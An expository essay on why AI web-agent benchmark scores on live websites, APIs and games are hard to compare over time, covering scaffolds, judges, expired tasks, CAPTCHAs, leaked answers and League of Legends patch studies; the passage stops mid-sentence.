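# Measuring the progress of AI agents in environments that keep changing

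## Why a changed score on a live environment is ambiguous

An AI agent is an AI model together with the software that lets it act, for example by clicking through a website, calling an API (an interface through which programs exchange requests and data) or playing a game. That software is called the scaffold, or sometimes the harness. Developers and outside testers measure agents by setting them tasks and counting how many they complete. That count can rise over several months because agents have improved, because the websites, APIs and games have changed, or both. For example, a redesigned checkout page can change a score as easily as a better model can.

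Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, and a trial as one attempt at that task. A saved run is the stored record of an attempt. The judge, which can be a program, a second AI model or a person, decides whether the attempt succeeded. A good judge does not rely on the agent's report. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, for example, the judge should check whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

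The environment is whatever the agent acts on. Some testers build their own, such as a mock shop on their own server. Others use a live benchmark, which is a set of tasks run on an environment that the testers do not control. WebVoyager, one of the most widely used, has 643 tasks on 15 sites, including Amazon, GitHub and Google Flights. Live benchmarks appeal to testers because they are realistic. Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) note in *Emergence WebVoyager* that real sites have date pickers, pop-ups and endlessly scrolling pages that mock sites often lack. However, the owners of real sites can change them on any day without telling anyone. An environment version is the state of an environment at a given date or release. Game patches, the updates by which developers change a game's rules or characters, usually have version numbers. Websites rarely do, so testers have to identify their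 versions by date.

### The parts of a score

A score on a live benchmark is a joint product:

score = f(model, scaffold, environment version, task list, judge, date) + noise

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, writes a similar equation with an added term for the computing budget each run may use, and calls it an "accounting identity". Costa does not fit the equation to data. It serves as a checklist of what must stay the same before we can attribute a difference between two scores to a difference between the models.

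The model and the scaffold together make up the agent, and testers tend to underestimate how much the scaffold matters. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 77 everyday tasks on the live web, such as planning trips and comparing products. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 32.47% of them in the Codex scaffold and 12.99% in Qwen Code. The scaffold doesn't account for the whole gap, because the Codex runs also used a higher reasoning effort setting. In a single scaffold, GPT-6 Sol passed 29.87% of the tasks at the lowest effort setting and 45.45% at the highest. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching scaffolds changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real code, by up to 11% for one model and up to 15% for another.

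Changing the scaffold can even reverse a ranking. In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) moved existing benchmarks into one shared scaffold. On a set of retail customer-service tasks, GPT-4o had led GPT-3.5-Turbo by 61.2% to 20.0%, but in the new scaffold it trailed by 28.7% to 55.7%. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a rule-based program with no language model scored 96.8 against 97.5 for leading agents. The scaffold retried failed calls, removed duplicate records and assembled the final answer, which left the model little to do. A rising trend on such a benchmark would mostly reflect changes to scaffolds. Testers do make such changes. Epoch AI significantly upgraded its own scaffold for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, so scores from before and after the upgrade come from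 different scaffolds under the same benchmark name.

The task list changes as well as the environment, because some tasks expire and testers replace them or update their dates. *Fara-1.5* (2026), a report on computer-use agents, describes refreshing time-sensitive tasks for each benchmark for this reason.

The choice of judge can change a score by more than the progress being measured. *An Illusion of Progress* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) graded the same runs of OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, in several ways. Human graders put its success rate at 61.3%. An automatic judge put it at 71.8% when built on GPT-4o and 58.3% when built on o4-mini.

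The remaining factor is the date, which covers anything that varies over time without a version number, such as a temporary outage, a task about shops that are "open now", or a hosted model that its vendor updates under the same name. The date can affect a score both when the agent acts and when the judge grades. Huang and colleagues' judge checks an agent's claims against the live pages it cited. One fixed set of saved runs averaged 68.98% when graded immediately and 61.42% when graded 30 days later, because prices and availability had changed. The team also ran three agents afresh 30 days apart and found no systematic decline, so the drop appears to come from answers going stale rather than tasks getting harder.

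In practice, several parts of an evaluation change at once. OpenAI reported 87% for Operator on WebVoyager, while Akkil and colleagues measured 68.6%. But Akkil and colleagues had rewritten the task list, required each task to be done on a named site, and tested at a later date. The two totals don't show how much of the 18-point gap is due to each change. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that testers pin and disclose application versions and scaffolds, and state the evaluation date. On a live benchmark, testers can do all of this except pin the application, because someone else controls it.

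### A worked example

Suppose a team tests an agent on a live shopping site in January, and it completes 40% of the tasks. In July, a new agent completes 55%, and the old agent, unchanged, completes only 28%. The task list and the judge are the same in both months.

| | January's environment | July's environment |
|---|---|---|
| **Old agent** | 40% | 28% |
| **New agent** | never observed | 55% |

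A leaderboard that records each agent once, on release, would show the diagonal of this table: 40% and then 55%, an apparent gain of 15 points. The two agents faced different environments, though. Within July's column they faced the same one, and there the new agent leads by 27 points. The 12 points between these figures are what the old agent lost while nothing about it changed:

55 − 40 = (55 − 28) + (28 − 40) = 27 − 12 = 15

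(The example ignores noise. With 100 tasks run once each, and the two runs treated as independent, a 12-point fall has a standard error of nearly 7 points, and a real team would want more runs before leaning on it.)

The empty cell, the new agent's score on January's site, is harder to fill. The new agent did not exist in January, and by July that version of the site was gone. The other three numbers do not determine what the new agent would have scored. If the site's changes lowered every agent's score by the same number of points, it would have scored 55 + 12 = 67% in January (or about 68% if the drop is equal in logits, a scale based on the odds of success). If instead 30% of the tasks had become impossible for any agent, and these were a representative sample of the list, the old agent would keep seven tenths of its 40%, which is the observed 28%. The new agent's January score would then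 have been about 79%, since 55% is seven tenths of that. Or a redesigned menu might confuse the old agent but not the new one, in which case the missing score is 55%.

All three accounts fit the three observed numbers exactly, but they imply different leads for the new agent on January's site, of 27, 39 and 15 points respectively.

### Two gains, and who needs which

So a trend can describe either of two gains. The current-environment gain is the new agent's score minus the old agent's when both run on today's version of the environment, here 27 points. The original-environment gain is the same difference on the version the old agent first faced, here the missing score minus 40. The two gains are equal only if the change in the environment lowers both agents' scores by the same number of points.

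A company deciding in July whether to replace its old agent needs the current-environment gain, because its customers will use July's site. The old agent's January score is irrelevant to that choice. Xue and colleagues made this kind of comparison by running six agents of different ages on the same 300 live tasks. Human graders gave SeeAct, released in early 2024, a success rate of 30.7%. Three later agents scored between 28.0% and 30.0%, while Operator reached 61.3%. The scores of close to 90% that developers were reporting on WebVoyager had suggested much broader improvement among newer agents.

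A forecaster who fitted a curve to scores up to January, and predicted when agents would pass 80%, was predicting scores on the test as it stood in January. July's 55% belongs on that curve only after a correction for changes to the site. The point to plot is the missing cell, the July agent's score on the January site. Costa argues more generally that a dated forecast is a claim about a particular version of a measuring system, and that it should state how the forecaster has linked one version to the next. The original-environment gain also suits anyone who wants a long series in fixed units, for instance to check whether progress sped up after a certain year.

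Neither of these gains is truer than the other, because both comparisons can be biased. Running the old agent in July puts it at a disadvantage, since its developers never saw those pages. Running the new agent on January's pages has the opposite bias, though it could instead favour the new agent if solutions to January's tasks have since entered its training data. The 15-point diagonal is the change in success for users who had the old agent in January and the new one in July, but it doesn't measure the agents alone.

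### Why more dates do not help

A longer series of scores does not by itself resolve the ambiguity. Suppose the team tests a new agent every month for a year, each only once, in the month of its release. If each score is the agent's ability minus the environment's difficulty that month, both in percentage points, the team has twelve scores and twenty-four unknowns. Raising both the ability of June's agent and June's difficulty by five points leaves June's score unchanged, and the same holds for each month separately. A rise from 40% to 55% over the year is therefore equally consistent with agents of constant ability on a site that became easier and rapidly improving agents on a site that became harder.

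Even if ability and difficulty both follow straight lines, we can estimate only the difference between the two slopes from the scores, not either slope alone. More months of data make that estimate more precise, but this may do more harm than good if readers think the narrow error band describes the agents' progress. Testing ten agents each month instead of one gives a sound ranking within the month, but if the next month's ten are all new, the scores still can't be compared across months.

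Connecting scores from different dates requires overlap, meaning at least one agent run at more than one date. Overlap is hard to get. *xbench* (2025), a benchmark of professional work such as recruiting, lays out a grid of agent versions against evaluation dates, and many cells are empty because developers had either not yet released a version or already taken it offline. It proposes estimating each version's ability from the incomplete grid with item response theory, a statistical model from educational testing in which the chance of success depends on the gap between ability and task difficulty. That can work where the difficulty of a repeated task stays the same, but on a live site a task can become a different task even if its wording doesn't change.

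A score can also change because the reviewers changed. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) analysed 2,611 recordings of job interviews conducted by an AI agent, which human reviewers had scored in batches over five months. A second reviewer joined in May and, on the same batches, scored 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first. Between 9 May and 10 August, the raw average rose by only 0.13 standard deviations. After adjustment for who did the scoring, the rise was 0.48, so the change in reviewers had hidden most of it. The adjustment was possible because one reviewer scored every batch and both reviewers scored nine of them. Zhang and Esposito point out that without this overlap, a firm cannot separate a change in its reviewers from a change in its agent. The adjusted trend still combines changes in the agent with changes in its environment, here the people being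 interviewed. The share of them applying for software jobs rose from 17% to 27% between March and May.

### Corrections as ways of filling a cell

Every correction for a changing environment supplies a cell that the original testing left empty, either by observing it or by estimating it.

Rerunning the old agent in July produces the 28% score. An agent kept for this purpose is called a reference agent, and it gives the current-environment gain directly, provided that the agent is unchanged and its model is still available. Regrading saved runs changes the grading date while keeping the date on which the agent acted fixed. This shows how much of a change comes from the judge, or from the pages the judge consults, but not how the agent would perform on the new site.

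Freezing or rebuilding an old environment can fill the empty cell directly. *TimeWarp* (2026), which tests web agents on rebuilt past versions of sites, argues that meaningful changes to the web take so long that following them live with repeated experiments is nearly impractical. The team could run the new agent on a copy of January's site to measure the original-environment gain. The accuracy of that measurement would depend on how closely the copy matched the original site.

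Other corrections work by calculation. When some tasks have expired, testers can recompute every cell using only the tasks that are valid at both dates, though this makes the test smaller and perhaps easier. For games in which agents play one another across many patches, rating systems estimate the missing cells from the matches that took place. Concept drift is a change over time in the data a model receives or in what counts as a right answer. Methods for detecting it help testers decide where one column should end and the next begin, which is hard on a website with no version numbers, but they don't fill in missing cells.

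Linking estimates a missing cell from anchors, which are tasks or agents that appear in both versions of a test. The 67% in the worked example is the simplest kind of link. Its only anchor is the old agent, and it depends entirely on the assumption that the new agent would have lost the same 12 points.

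## How websites and APIs change and what this does to scores

A change to a website or an API can make a task harder, easier or impossible. It can also cause the judge to grade wrongly even though the task itself hasn't changed. Testers need to know which of these has happened, because the remedies differ. They can remove an impossible task, and they can often fix a grading error by regrading the saved run. A task that has become harder is more difficult to deal with, since one agent may fail it while another still succeeds.

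### Content and dates

Prices, stock and listings change daily on many sites. If the judge compares an agent's answer with a stored answer, a correct answer will soon count as a failure. New content can also change how hard a task is. One WebVoyager task asks for a vegetarian lasagna recipe that uses zucchini and has at least four stars. It gets easier as the site adds recipes, and it would become impossible if the only matching recipe's rating fell below four stars.

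Expired dates make tasks impossible. Akkil and colleagues audited all 643 WebVoyager tasks and found fixed dates in more than 75 of them. One task is to find a hotel in Bali from 1 to 4 January 2024, which booking sites can no longer offer. Testers usually move such dates into the future, but this can change the difficulty. On many calendars an agent has to click forward one month at a time, so a date ten months away takes more clicks than one next week. The developers of Agent-E, a web agent, added eight months to the original dates, while many other teams gave no details. Akkil and colleagues' version, Emergence WebVoyager, uses a script that sets each date a fixed number of days after the test, such as 20. This keeps the number of clicks roughly constant, though hotels may still be fuller in some months than in others.

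In tasks that depend on the hour, such as finding locksmiths "open now", Akkil and colleagues replaced "now" with 10 a.m.

### Layout, workflow and removed features

A redesign can make a task easier by cutting steps or labelling buttons more clearly. It can also make the task harder, especially for an agent trained on the old pages. *WebCanvas* (Pan, Kong et al., 2024) compared GPT-4 with MindAct, a model trained in 2023 on saved pages from the Mind2Web dataset. On 40 tasks using saved pages, MindAct got 44.3% of steps right and GPT-4 got 28.4%. On the live sites about a year later, MindAct reached only 25.5% of the required milestones, against 41.1% for GPT-4. This is what we would expect if MindAct had learned the old layouts. However, some of the reversal must come from a difference in scoring, because the live test accepted any route while the saved-page test accepted only the recorded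 action at each step, which suits a model trained on such recordings.

Layout changes also cause grading errors. Many automatic judges check for a particular web address or page element, and a redesign can break that check even if the agent has done the task. Pan and colleagues' judge checks for "key nodes", the steps that every route to the goal must include. Where possible, it identifies them by web address, because addresses tend to outlast buttons and menus. Xue and colleagues consider even this approach too sensitive to updates.

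When a site removes a feature or closes down, tasks that need it become impossible. Pan and colleagues sampled 780 Mind2Web tasks about a year after the dataset's release and found that 96 of them (12%) had expired. They had already excluded tasks that mentioned specific dates or times, so the 12% reflects changes to the sites rather than dates that had passed. They dropped another 142 tasks that were ambiguous or hard to grade and monitored the remaining 542 for three months, during which 7 more expired and the recorded route changed for another 11.

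Seven expired tasks in a quarter is about 5% a year, well below the original 12%. The rate is uncertain with so few cases, and the first round of screening had probably removed the most fragile tasks. In a 2025 paper, Xue and colleagues examined 650 randomly chosen Mind2Web tasks and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated reference routes. That figure is much higher partly because more time had passed. It also includes tasks that an agent could still complete by another route, and the sample did not exclude tasks with dates. I would therefore not use the 12% and 47% figures to estimate a decay rate.

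### Regional variants

Many sites show different pages to visitors from different countries. ESPN may leave ice hockey off its homepage for some visitors, Amazon changes its language, and sites in the EU often open with a cookie banner. These differences mostly make tasks harder or easier, but a missing section can make a task impossible.

An agent's location can have a large effect on its score. Pan and colleagues ran an agent built on GPT-3.5 on 104 live tasks, and it completed 16.5% from the United States, 21.2% from Singapore and 8.65% from the United Kingdom. The US score had a standard deviation of 2 points across three runs, so ordinary variation is unlikely to explain the UK result.

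Test location causes changes over time only when a team moves its tests to a data centre in another country, or when a site changes what it shows to visitors from a particular location. Readers often can't check for this. Only three of the eleven WebVoyager evaluations that Akkil and colleagues compared had a stated location.

### CAPTCHAs and blocking

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to let people through and keep programs out. WebVoyager tried to exclude sites that used them, but Amazon and Cambridge Dictionary, both in the benchmark, now sometimes show CAPTCHAs or refuse access when they suspect automation. The agent then can't complete the task, at least on that attempt, while a human visitor may notice no change. Akkil and colleagues expect such restrictions to increase as web agents become more common. If so, the spread of agents will itself lower scores on live benchmarks.

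Blocking may not affect all agents equally. *BrowserArena*, a platform that compares agents on user-submitted tasks, identifies CAPTCHAs, pop-up banners and direct navigation to web addresses as consistent sources of failure, and finds that language models differ in how they deal with them. A new bot-detection system could therefore change two agents' scores and the gap between them.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* gives a 2026 estimate of how often tasks break in this way. Its audit included 23 recorded failures on AssistantBench, a set of research tasks on the open web. The environment caused five of the 23, through problems such as dead search engines and CAPTCHA walls. In one run, DuckDuckGo returned an error and Google then showed a CAPTCHA. The sample is small, and a 95% interval for the share runs from about 10% to 42%. The audit also covered 23 failures on WebArena,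 where testers avoid CAPTCHAs by hosting the sites themselves. None of those tasks was broken, but the judge had wrongly failed the agent in five of them.

When a benchmark covers fewer sites, a single site that blocks an agent can lower the agent's score more. Emergence WebVoyager has 35 tasks for each of 14 sites and 45 for search engines, 535 in total. OpenAI's Operator completed all the tasks on Apple's site. If Apple had blocked it, its overall score would have fallen by 35/535, or 6.5 percentage points. Xue and colleagues' Online-Mind2Web spreads 300 tasks over 136 sites, so a typical site accounts for less than one percentage point.

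Temporary faults can look much like blocking in the results. Kara, Faisal and Nath point out in *WAREX* that benchmarks run in controlled environments leave out the network and server problems that real users meet. On a live benchmark, an outage on the day of the test lowers the score, and a rerun a week later may show an improvement even if the agent has not changed.

### Retired endpoints, new formats and quotas

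An API has no page on which an agent can look around for another way through. When a provider retires an endpoint, the address that handles one kind of request, any task that needs it becomes impossible unless another tool supplies the same data. Mo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LiveMCPBench*, cite a finding that 55.6% of the APIs in ToolBench, an earlier benchmark of tool use, were no longer available. (A successor, StableToolBench, simulates API responses instead.)

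A new response format has less predictable effects. Suppose a provider renames the field "price" to "amount". A language model reading the raw response will probably still find the price, while a scaffold with a fixed rule for extracting "price" will fail every time. If the judge uses the same rule, it may also fail agents that found the price. A new format can also make tasks easier, for instance if it includes clearer error messages.

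Quotas limit how many requests a user can make in a given period. A tighter quota makes a task harder, or impossible if the agent needs more requests than the quota allows. It penalises agents that explore a lot, and it can penalise a testing team that runs many copies of an agent at once from one account. Two teams could then get different scores from the same agent on the same day.

Mo and colleagues tried to limit these problems for tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools. They started from 5,588 server configurations, removed those that required access keys, and after further vetting kept 70 servers with 527 tools. They packaged these in Docker, which bundles software with everything it needs to run, so the tools' code stays the same from one test to the next. But the news and share prices that some of the tools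 fetch still change, and the set leaves out many of the commercial services that people use.

Because the data keep changing, Mo and colleagues use a language model to judge whether a run met the task's requirements, instead of comparing it with a stored answer. The judge agreed with human graders about 80% of the time, so it introduces errors of its own.

Judges can also depend on APIs and live pages. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam et al., 2026) introduced KNOWS, a benchmark of 110 tasks in which agents research a topic online and produce a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. Its grading scripts call Google's APIs and look up pages on the live web. If a lookup fails, the script can record a failed step, and if a source is unreachable, it can pass the step without checking it. Of 2,508 steps graded for Comet, the best-performing agent, only 10 passed without a real check.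 Another 80 failed because the check could not run, though the usual reason was that the agent had left out required content.

### What testers did to WebVoyager

WebVoyager's creators have not maintained it, so each developer has had to decide what to do about tasks that no longer work. Akkil and colleagues collected the choices that developers made:

| Agent | Tasks run | Judge | Published score |
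|---|---|---|---|
| Wilbur | all 643 | automatic | 53% |
| WebVoyager's own agent | all 643 | human and automatic | 57% |
| Agent-E | all 643 | human | 73.2% |
| Agent-E with self-checking | all 643 | human | 81.2% |
| Convergence | 640 | automatic, then human check | 82% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 635, some reworded | automatic | 85.8% |
| Operator | unknown number removed | unknown | 87% |
| Browser Use | 588 | automatic, with humans rechecking failures | 89% |
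| Project Mariner with tree search | unknown number removed | human | 90.5% |

Every score of 82% or more in this table comes from a shortened task list. Later agents were probably better, but they also faced more expired tasks, so their developers had more reason to remove some. We therefore can't tell from this table whether the high scores come from better agents or shorter lists.

However, some of the changes clearly made the test easier. Browser Use dropped 55 tasks as "impossible", but Akkil and colleagues judged many of them merely difficult. If all 55 counted as failures, Browser Use's score would fall from 89% to about 81%. Skyvern changed a request for a "five-star" chocolate chip cookie recipe to one with at least 4.5 stars, so the agent didn't have to go through page after page of results. Browser Use's reviewers also rechecked runs that the automatic judge had marked as failed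 or unknown but not those it had marked as successful, so they could only raise the score.

Rules for scoring blocked runs also differed. Wilbur and Agent-E counted runs blocked by CAPTCHAs or rate limits as failures, and most other developers didn't report how they scored them.

These differences also matter for interpreting the gap between OpenAI's 87% for Operator and Akkil and colleagues' 68.6%. Web change is unlikely to explain all of it, because Emergence WebVoyager's rules remove many of the ways it could have lowered Operator's score. Task dates are always in the future, a person may solve a CAPTCHA on a site the task needs, and testers may retry a run after an outage. Redesigned pages could still have lowered the score.

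Akkil and colleagues also made the task list harder in places by replacing tasks that barely required using a website with more demanding ones. Two researchers reviewed each task against written criteria and agreed 95.9% of the time. OpenAI's judging method and the tasks it removed are unknown. To isolate the effect of web change, someone would have to rerun OpenAI's task list with OpenAI's judge and rules.

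### Answers that leak onto the web

A benchmark can also get easier after its release because its answers become public. Researchers publish the tasks, and sometimes reference answers or records of successful runs, and search engines index those pages. An agent that searches for the task's wording may then find the solution near the top of the results and copy it. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* calls this search-time contamination. Unlike contamination of a model's training data, it can help an old, unchanged agent, as long as the agent can search.

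Ordinary search results make some tasks easy. Xue and colleagues built a deliberately simple agent that sends one query to Google and opens a link from the results. It solved 51% of 100 sampled WebVoyager tasks, but only 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web. Akkil and colleagues estimate that about 15% of WebVoyager's tasks are factual questions, such as the men's 100-metre world record, that a model may be able to answer from its training or can answer with a simple search. Even without a leak, then, a score can depend heavily on whether the rules allow outside searches. OSU NLP Group's *Online-Mind2Web Leaderboard* tells testers to start each task on the named website and not on Google.

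Tasks designed not to expire can be more vulnerable to leaks. A question with a permanent answer won't go out of date, but once someone posts the answer online, agents can look it up indefinitely. A question about today's cheapest flight avoids this problem but is much harder to grade. Testers can't simply ban searching on the open web, because finding information is part of the skill they want to measure.

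*Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark of 130 long research tasks, allows answers that change over time but excludes those that change constantly, such as exchange rates. Its developers keep a private test set and hide the grading scripts for it. KNOWS instead checks whether the information in an agent's finished document could have come from the pages it visited. This catches an agent that relied on memory but might miss one that found a leaked answer, since the page with the leak would be among those it visited.

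### Keeping task lists current

Online-Mind2Web's maintainers replace tasks that have stopped working. The change log on Hugging Face's *Online-Mind2Web* page shows that they updated 36 of the 300 tasks on 3 November 2025, because the tasks were no longer valid or the sites used CAPTCHAs. They updated ten more by 2 January 2026, bringing the two-month total to 15% of the benchmark. Of six tasks updated in April 2025, three needed another update in November.

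The maintainers try to keep each replacement on the same website and to match its "reference length", the number of steps a human annotator needed. Reference length tracks difficulty to some extent. Xue and colleagues' simple search agent solved nearly half of the short tasks it tried, 18% of the medium ones and 3% of the long ones. But two tasks of the same length on the same site aren't necessarily equally hard for agents, and can differ a good deal. The November replacements have a date added to their IDs, so readers can tell old tasks from new. The maintainers also plan to revise simple tasks once agents' scores approach the ceiling, which would make the benchmark harder even if no website changed.

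*Mind2Web 2* relies more on its design to cope with changes to websites. Its tasks don't require a particular website, and its judges check the final answer and its sources, not the route the agent took. If one site closes, an agent may find the same information elsewhere. The developers promise to review the tasks periodically and to update or replace any task whose difficulty changes significantly because the web has changed, but they give no schedule.

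KNOWS has the most specific policy of the three. It lists 23 web addresses and 20 tasks whose grading depends on data taken from websites, and its developers commit to checking these by hand periodically. They will log every change as a new version of the benchmark and archive the old versions. Such an archive preserves the tasks and grading scripts but not the websites, so it helps readers interpret an old score but not reproduce the conditions behind it.

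Pan and colleagues automated part of this work. They recorded a working route for each task, and their software periodically replays the route and reports any failure. A person then repairs or deletes the task. The 18 repairs and deletions in the first three months each took about half as much human work as annotating a task from scratch. Because the method tests only the recorded route, it can flag a task that an agent could still complete another way, or miss a change that misleads agents without breaking the replay.

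Version records are useful only if they appear next to the scores. OSU NLP Group's leaderboard for *Online Mind2Web* plots each agent's success rate against its release date and draws a trend line. The current task list includes at least 46 tasks that were not on it when Xue and colleagues tested Operator in early 2025. Princeton's leaderboard for the same benchmark lists each model's release month but not the date of the run or the version of the task list, and every entry is based on a single run.

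## What game patches do to players and to predictions about them

Unlike most website owners, game developers publish notes on each patch, and hundreds of thousands of recorded matches are available from before and after. This makes games a good place to study how changes to an environment affect performance, although most of the recorded players are people rather than AI agents.

Most of the research covers League of Legends, Dota 2 and Heroes of the Storm, which share the same basic design. Two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Before the match, each player picks one character from a list of 90 or more, and in competitive play the teams can also ban characters they don't want to face.

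### What a patch contains

A buff makes a character stronger, for example by raising its armour from 19 to 23. A nerf makes it weaker, for example by shrinking the radius of a spell. One patch usually contains many of both. *Nerfs, Buffs and Bugs* (Kica, La Manna and colleagues) classified 7,710 changes from the 164 League of Legends patches released up to February 2016. The median patch had 34 changes to gameplay, 5 to visuals and 2 bug fixes, and the largest had 223 gameplay changes. The journal version, *On the Impact of Software Patching on Gameplay* (Claypool, Kica and colleagues, 2017), reports an average of about two gameplay changes a day. Riot Games, the developer, now schedules balance patches every two weeks, according to *Change is Hard* (2026).

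A comparison of scores before and after a patch therefore measures the combined effect of dozens of changes. Counting the buffs and nerfs in the notes doesn't predict that effect well. Kica's team also collected 465,000 ranked games, and found that the win rate of Urgot, an unpopular character, fell by 29.5% after eight buffs. Players picked Urgot in 1% of games, up from 0.5%, and the team suspects that the newcomers had little practice with a difficult character. With pick rates that low, chance may also have played a part. Another character, Kalista, won 4.9% more after three nerfs. The same patch also strengthened several fighters that are good at killing marksmen, and Kalista is a marksman who escapes better than most.

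These explanations are guesses made after the fact, but they show how a character can do worse after a patch strengthens it, or better after a patch weakens it. Different people may start playing it, or its opponents may change.

### Rules change at once, strategies change later

A patch changes a game's rules as soon as it goes live, but players need time to work out how to play under the new ones. The strategies they currently treat as strongest make up the metagame, or "meta". Kokkinakis, York and colleagues (2021), in *Metagaming and metagames in Esports*, stress that the metagame depends on what players believe to be strong, which may differ from what is strong.

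Play after a patch has been described as a cycle. Players experiment, some strategies start to win, other players copy them, and play converges on a few favourites. The metagame then stays stable and eventually goes stale, until a new patch or a newly discovered strategy upsets it. No phase has a fixed length, and different parts of the map can settle at different times. Under the same patch, players at different skill levels can favour different characters, and so can teams in different regions, which mostly practise against nearby teams.

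A patch can indirectly affect parts of a game that the developer did not change. *Off The Beaten Lane* (Cook, Summerville and Colton, 2017) gives an example in which a developer improves an item that benefits one character, so players pick that character more often. A second character, used mainly to counter the first, then becomes more valuable. These effects may take weeks to emerge.

The metagame can also move without a patch, because players keep inventing ways to beat the current favourites. In *A Framework for Predicting the Impact of Game Balance Changes*, Saravanan and Guzdial (2024) tried to predict where the metagame would settle after a change. They used Pokémon Showdown, an online battle simulator in which a match usually takes less than five minutes. One program plays large numbers of battles, while another uses statistics about which characters are popular to build new teams.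 The playing program only has to match an average human, since average players have the most influence on what is popular. The method predicted the outcomes of past balance changes with high accuracy.

### Before and after 62 patches

He, Burghardt and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Effects of Software Patches in a Multiplayer Online Battle Arena Game*, set out to measure what patches do to players of League of Legends. Their data cover 437,000 matches and 1.2 million players from mid-2014 to the end of 2016, a period with 62 patches. For each patch, they treated the matches before it as a control group and the matches after it as a treated group, much as in a drug trial. The quantity they wanted was

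τ(x) = E[Y(new version) − Y(old version) | X = x]

where Y is an outcome, such as a player's kills or a team's win, and X describes the match, including the characters on the team and the player's past record. Nobody can play the same match on both versions, so one of the two outcomes is always missing, like the empty cell in the January and July example. The team filled the gap by comparing different matches with similar characteristics.

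The researchers used causal trees to find out who gained and who lost. A causal tree splits the matches in two by a feature, such as whether the character Lucian is on the team, choosing splits that separate matches the patch affected differently. It then splits each group again, until the groups are too small or no further split is statistically significant, and calculates a before-and-after difference for each final group. For individual performance, the researchers built 1,550 trees, one for each of 25 popular characters at each patch.

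Two patches had much larger effects than the rest. Patch 4.20 raised the average player's kills by 0.5 per match, and patch 6.9 raised them by over 0.4. The patches just after 4.20 lowered kills slightly.

Win rates also changed for characters that Riot had left alone. Patch 6.9 mainly reworked the mages and did not change Lucian, but his win rate rose. In one subgroup, defined by which other characters were on the team, it rose by 17 percentage points. He et al. suggest that players picked more mages after the update and that Lucian does well against them. In patch 4.12, Riot strengthened Lucian and left Nami unchanged. Nami's overall win rate rose by 4.2 points, which was not statistically significant, but it rose by 18 points in a subgroup of teams that had both characters.

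Some movement of this kind is unavoidable because every match has one winning team and one losing team. If a character that makes up 3% of all picks goes from winning 50% of its matches to 55%, the average win rate of the other characters must fall, but by less than 0.2 points. Shifts of 17 or 18 points in particular groups must therefore come from how characters work together and against each other, or from chance. With 1,550 trees for kills alone, and several groups in each, some differences will pass a 5% significance test by chance.

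He and colleagues also claim more broadly in their abstract that the gap between good and bad players grows after a patch, but their statistics only weakly support this. For each feature, they took every split that used it and compared the patch's effect on players above and below the cutoff. Players with more kills per match in the past tended to gain more from patches, and players with more deaths tended to gain less, but both p-values were slightly above 0.05. They write that skilled players can take only "weak advantage" of the changes. They suggest that Riot's later patches may cancel such advantages, since the best players gained from patch 4.20 and then lost more than others in 4.21.

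Of the ten features the team examined, only the length of the break since the previous match passed the test. Players who had rested gained more from patches than players who went straight into another game, which the team attributes to fatigue. This result may be due to chance, however. If the tests were independent and none of the features mattered, there would still be about a 40% chance that at least one would pass at the 5% level.

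The main limitation is that nobody assigned players to the old or new version at random. The people who play in the week after a patch may differ from those who played the week before, and players are known to switch to characters that a patch has strengthened. Patch 4.20 is especially hard to interpret because it opened a pre-season, when matches don't count towards a player's seasonal ranking. Some players may have stayed away or played more recklessly, and either could change the number of kills. Before patch 6.9, kills had been unusually low in every group of players, so part of the rise afterwards may have been a return to normal. There was no group still playing the old version to compare against.

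### Kills and wins measure different things

If a patch caused players to make half a kill more per match, they would not necessarily have become more skilled. If a developer raises the damage of every weapon or lowers every character's health, kills will rise even if everyone plays exactly as before. Kills are an absolute measure. They count events in the game, so the total changes when the rules make those events more or less common.

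The same problem affects the claim about a widening gap. Suppose a patch raises everyone's kills by 10%. A strong player goes from 10 kills per match to 11, and a weak player from 4 to 4.4. The gap has grown from 6 kills to 6.6, but the ratio is the same, and the weak player's chance of beating the strong one may not have changed.

Win rate compares players with their opponents, so it cannot show whether players as a whole have improved. Because five players win each match and five lose, the average win rate is 50% under every patch, and it would stay at 50% even if every player became twice as good. Kica and colleagues found a mean of 49.6% across characters and patches, with a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points. The mean across characters can differ from 50% because it gives rarely picked characters the same weight as popular ones.

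A particular group's win rate can change only in relation to the players it faces. Matchmaking hides some of this change because it is designed to pair players of similar skill. Ratings calculated from wins and losses have the same limitation.

| Measure | If the environment becomes easier for everyone | If everyone improves equally |
|---|---|---|
| Average kills per match | Rises if killing becomes easier | May rise or fall, since the victims improve too |
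| Average win rate | Stays at 50% | Stays at 50% |
| Share of fixed tasks that agents complete | Rises | Rises |
| New agent's lead over an old one on the same environment version | Stays the same if both gain equally | Stays the same |

An agent's score on a live benchmark is an absolute measure, like a player's number of kills in a game. The current-environment gain is relative, so we can't use it to tell whether the website has become harder for both agents.

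### Some players lose more than others

Developers decide what to patch by looking at how people play, so patches don't affect players at random. Riot's published rules for major international tournaments call for weakening a character when teams pick or ban it in 90% of games during one patch, or in 80% during two patches in a row. Players who rely on the strongest characters are therefore likely to lose more from the next patch than other players.

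Kwak (2026), in *When the Rule-Maker Runs the World Championship*, measured this for the ten League of Legends world championships from 2016 to 2025. A language model scored 1,090 changes to characters from 1 to 3 by size, with a plus sign for buffs and a minus sign for nerfs. A team's exposure to the patches is then

exposure = Σ (share of the team's recent games with the character) × (sum of the character's scores)

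The sum covers all characters the team had played in the previous 100 days and counts only patches the team had not yet played in an official match.

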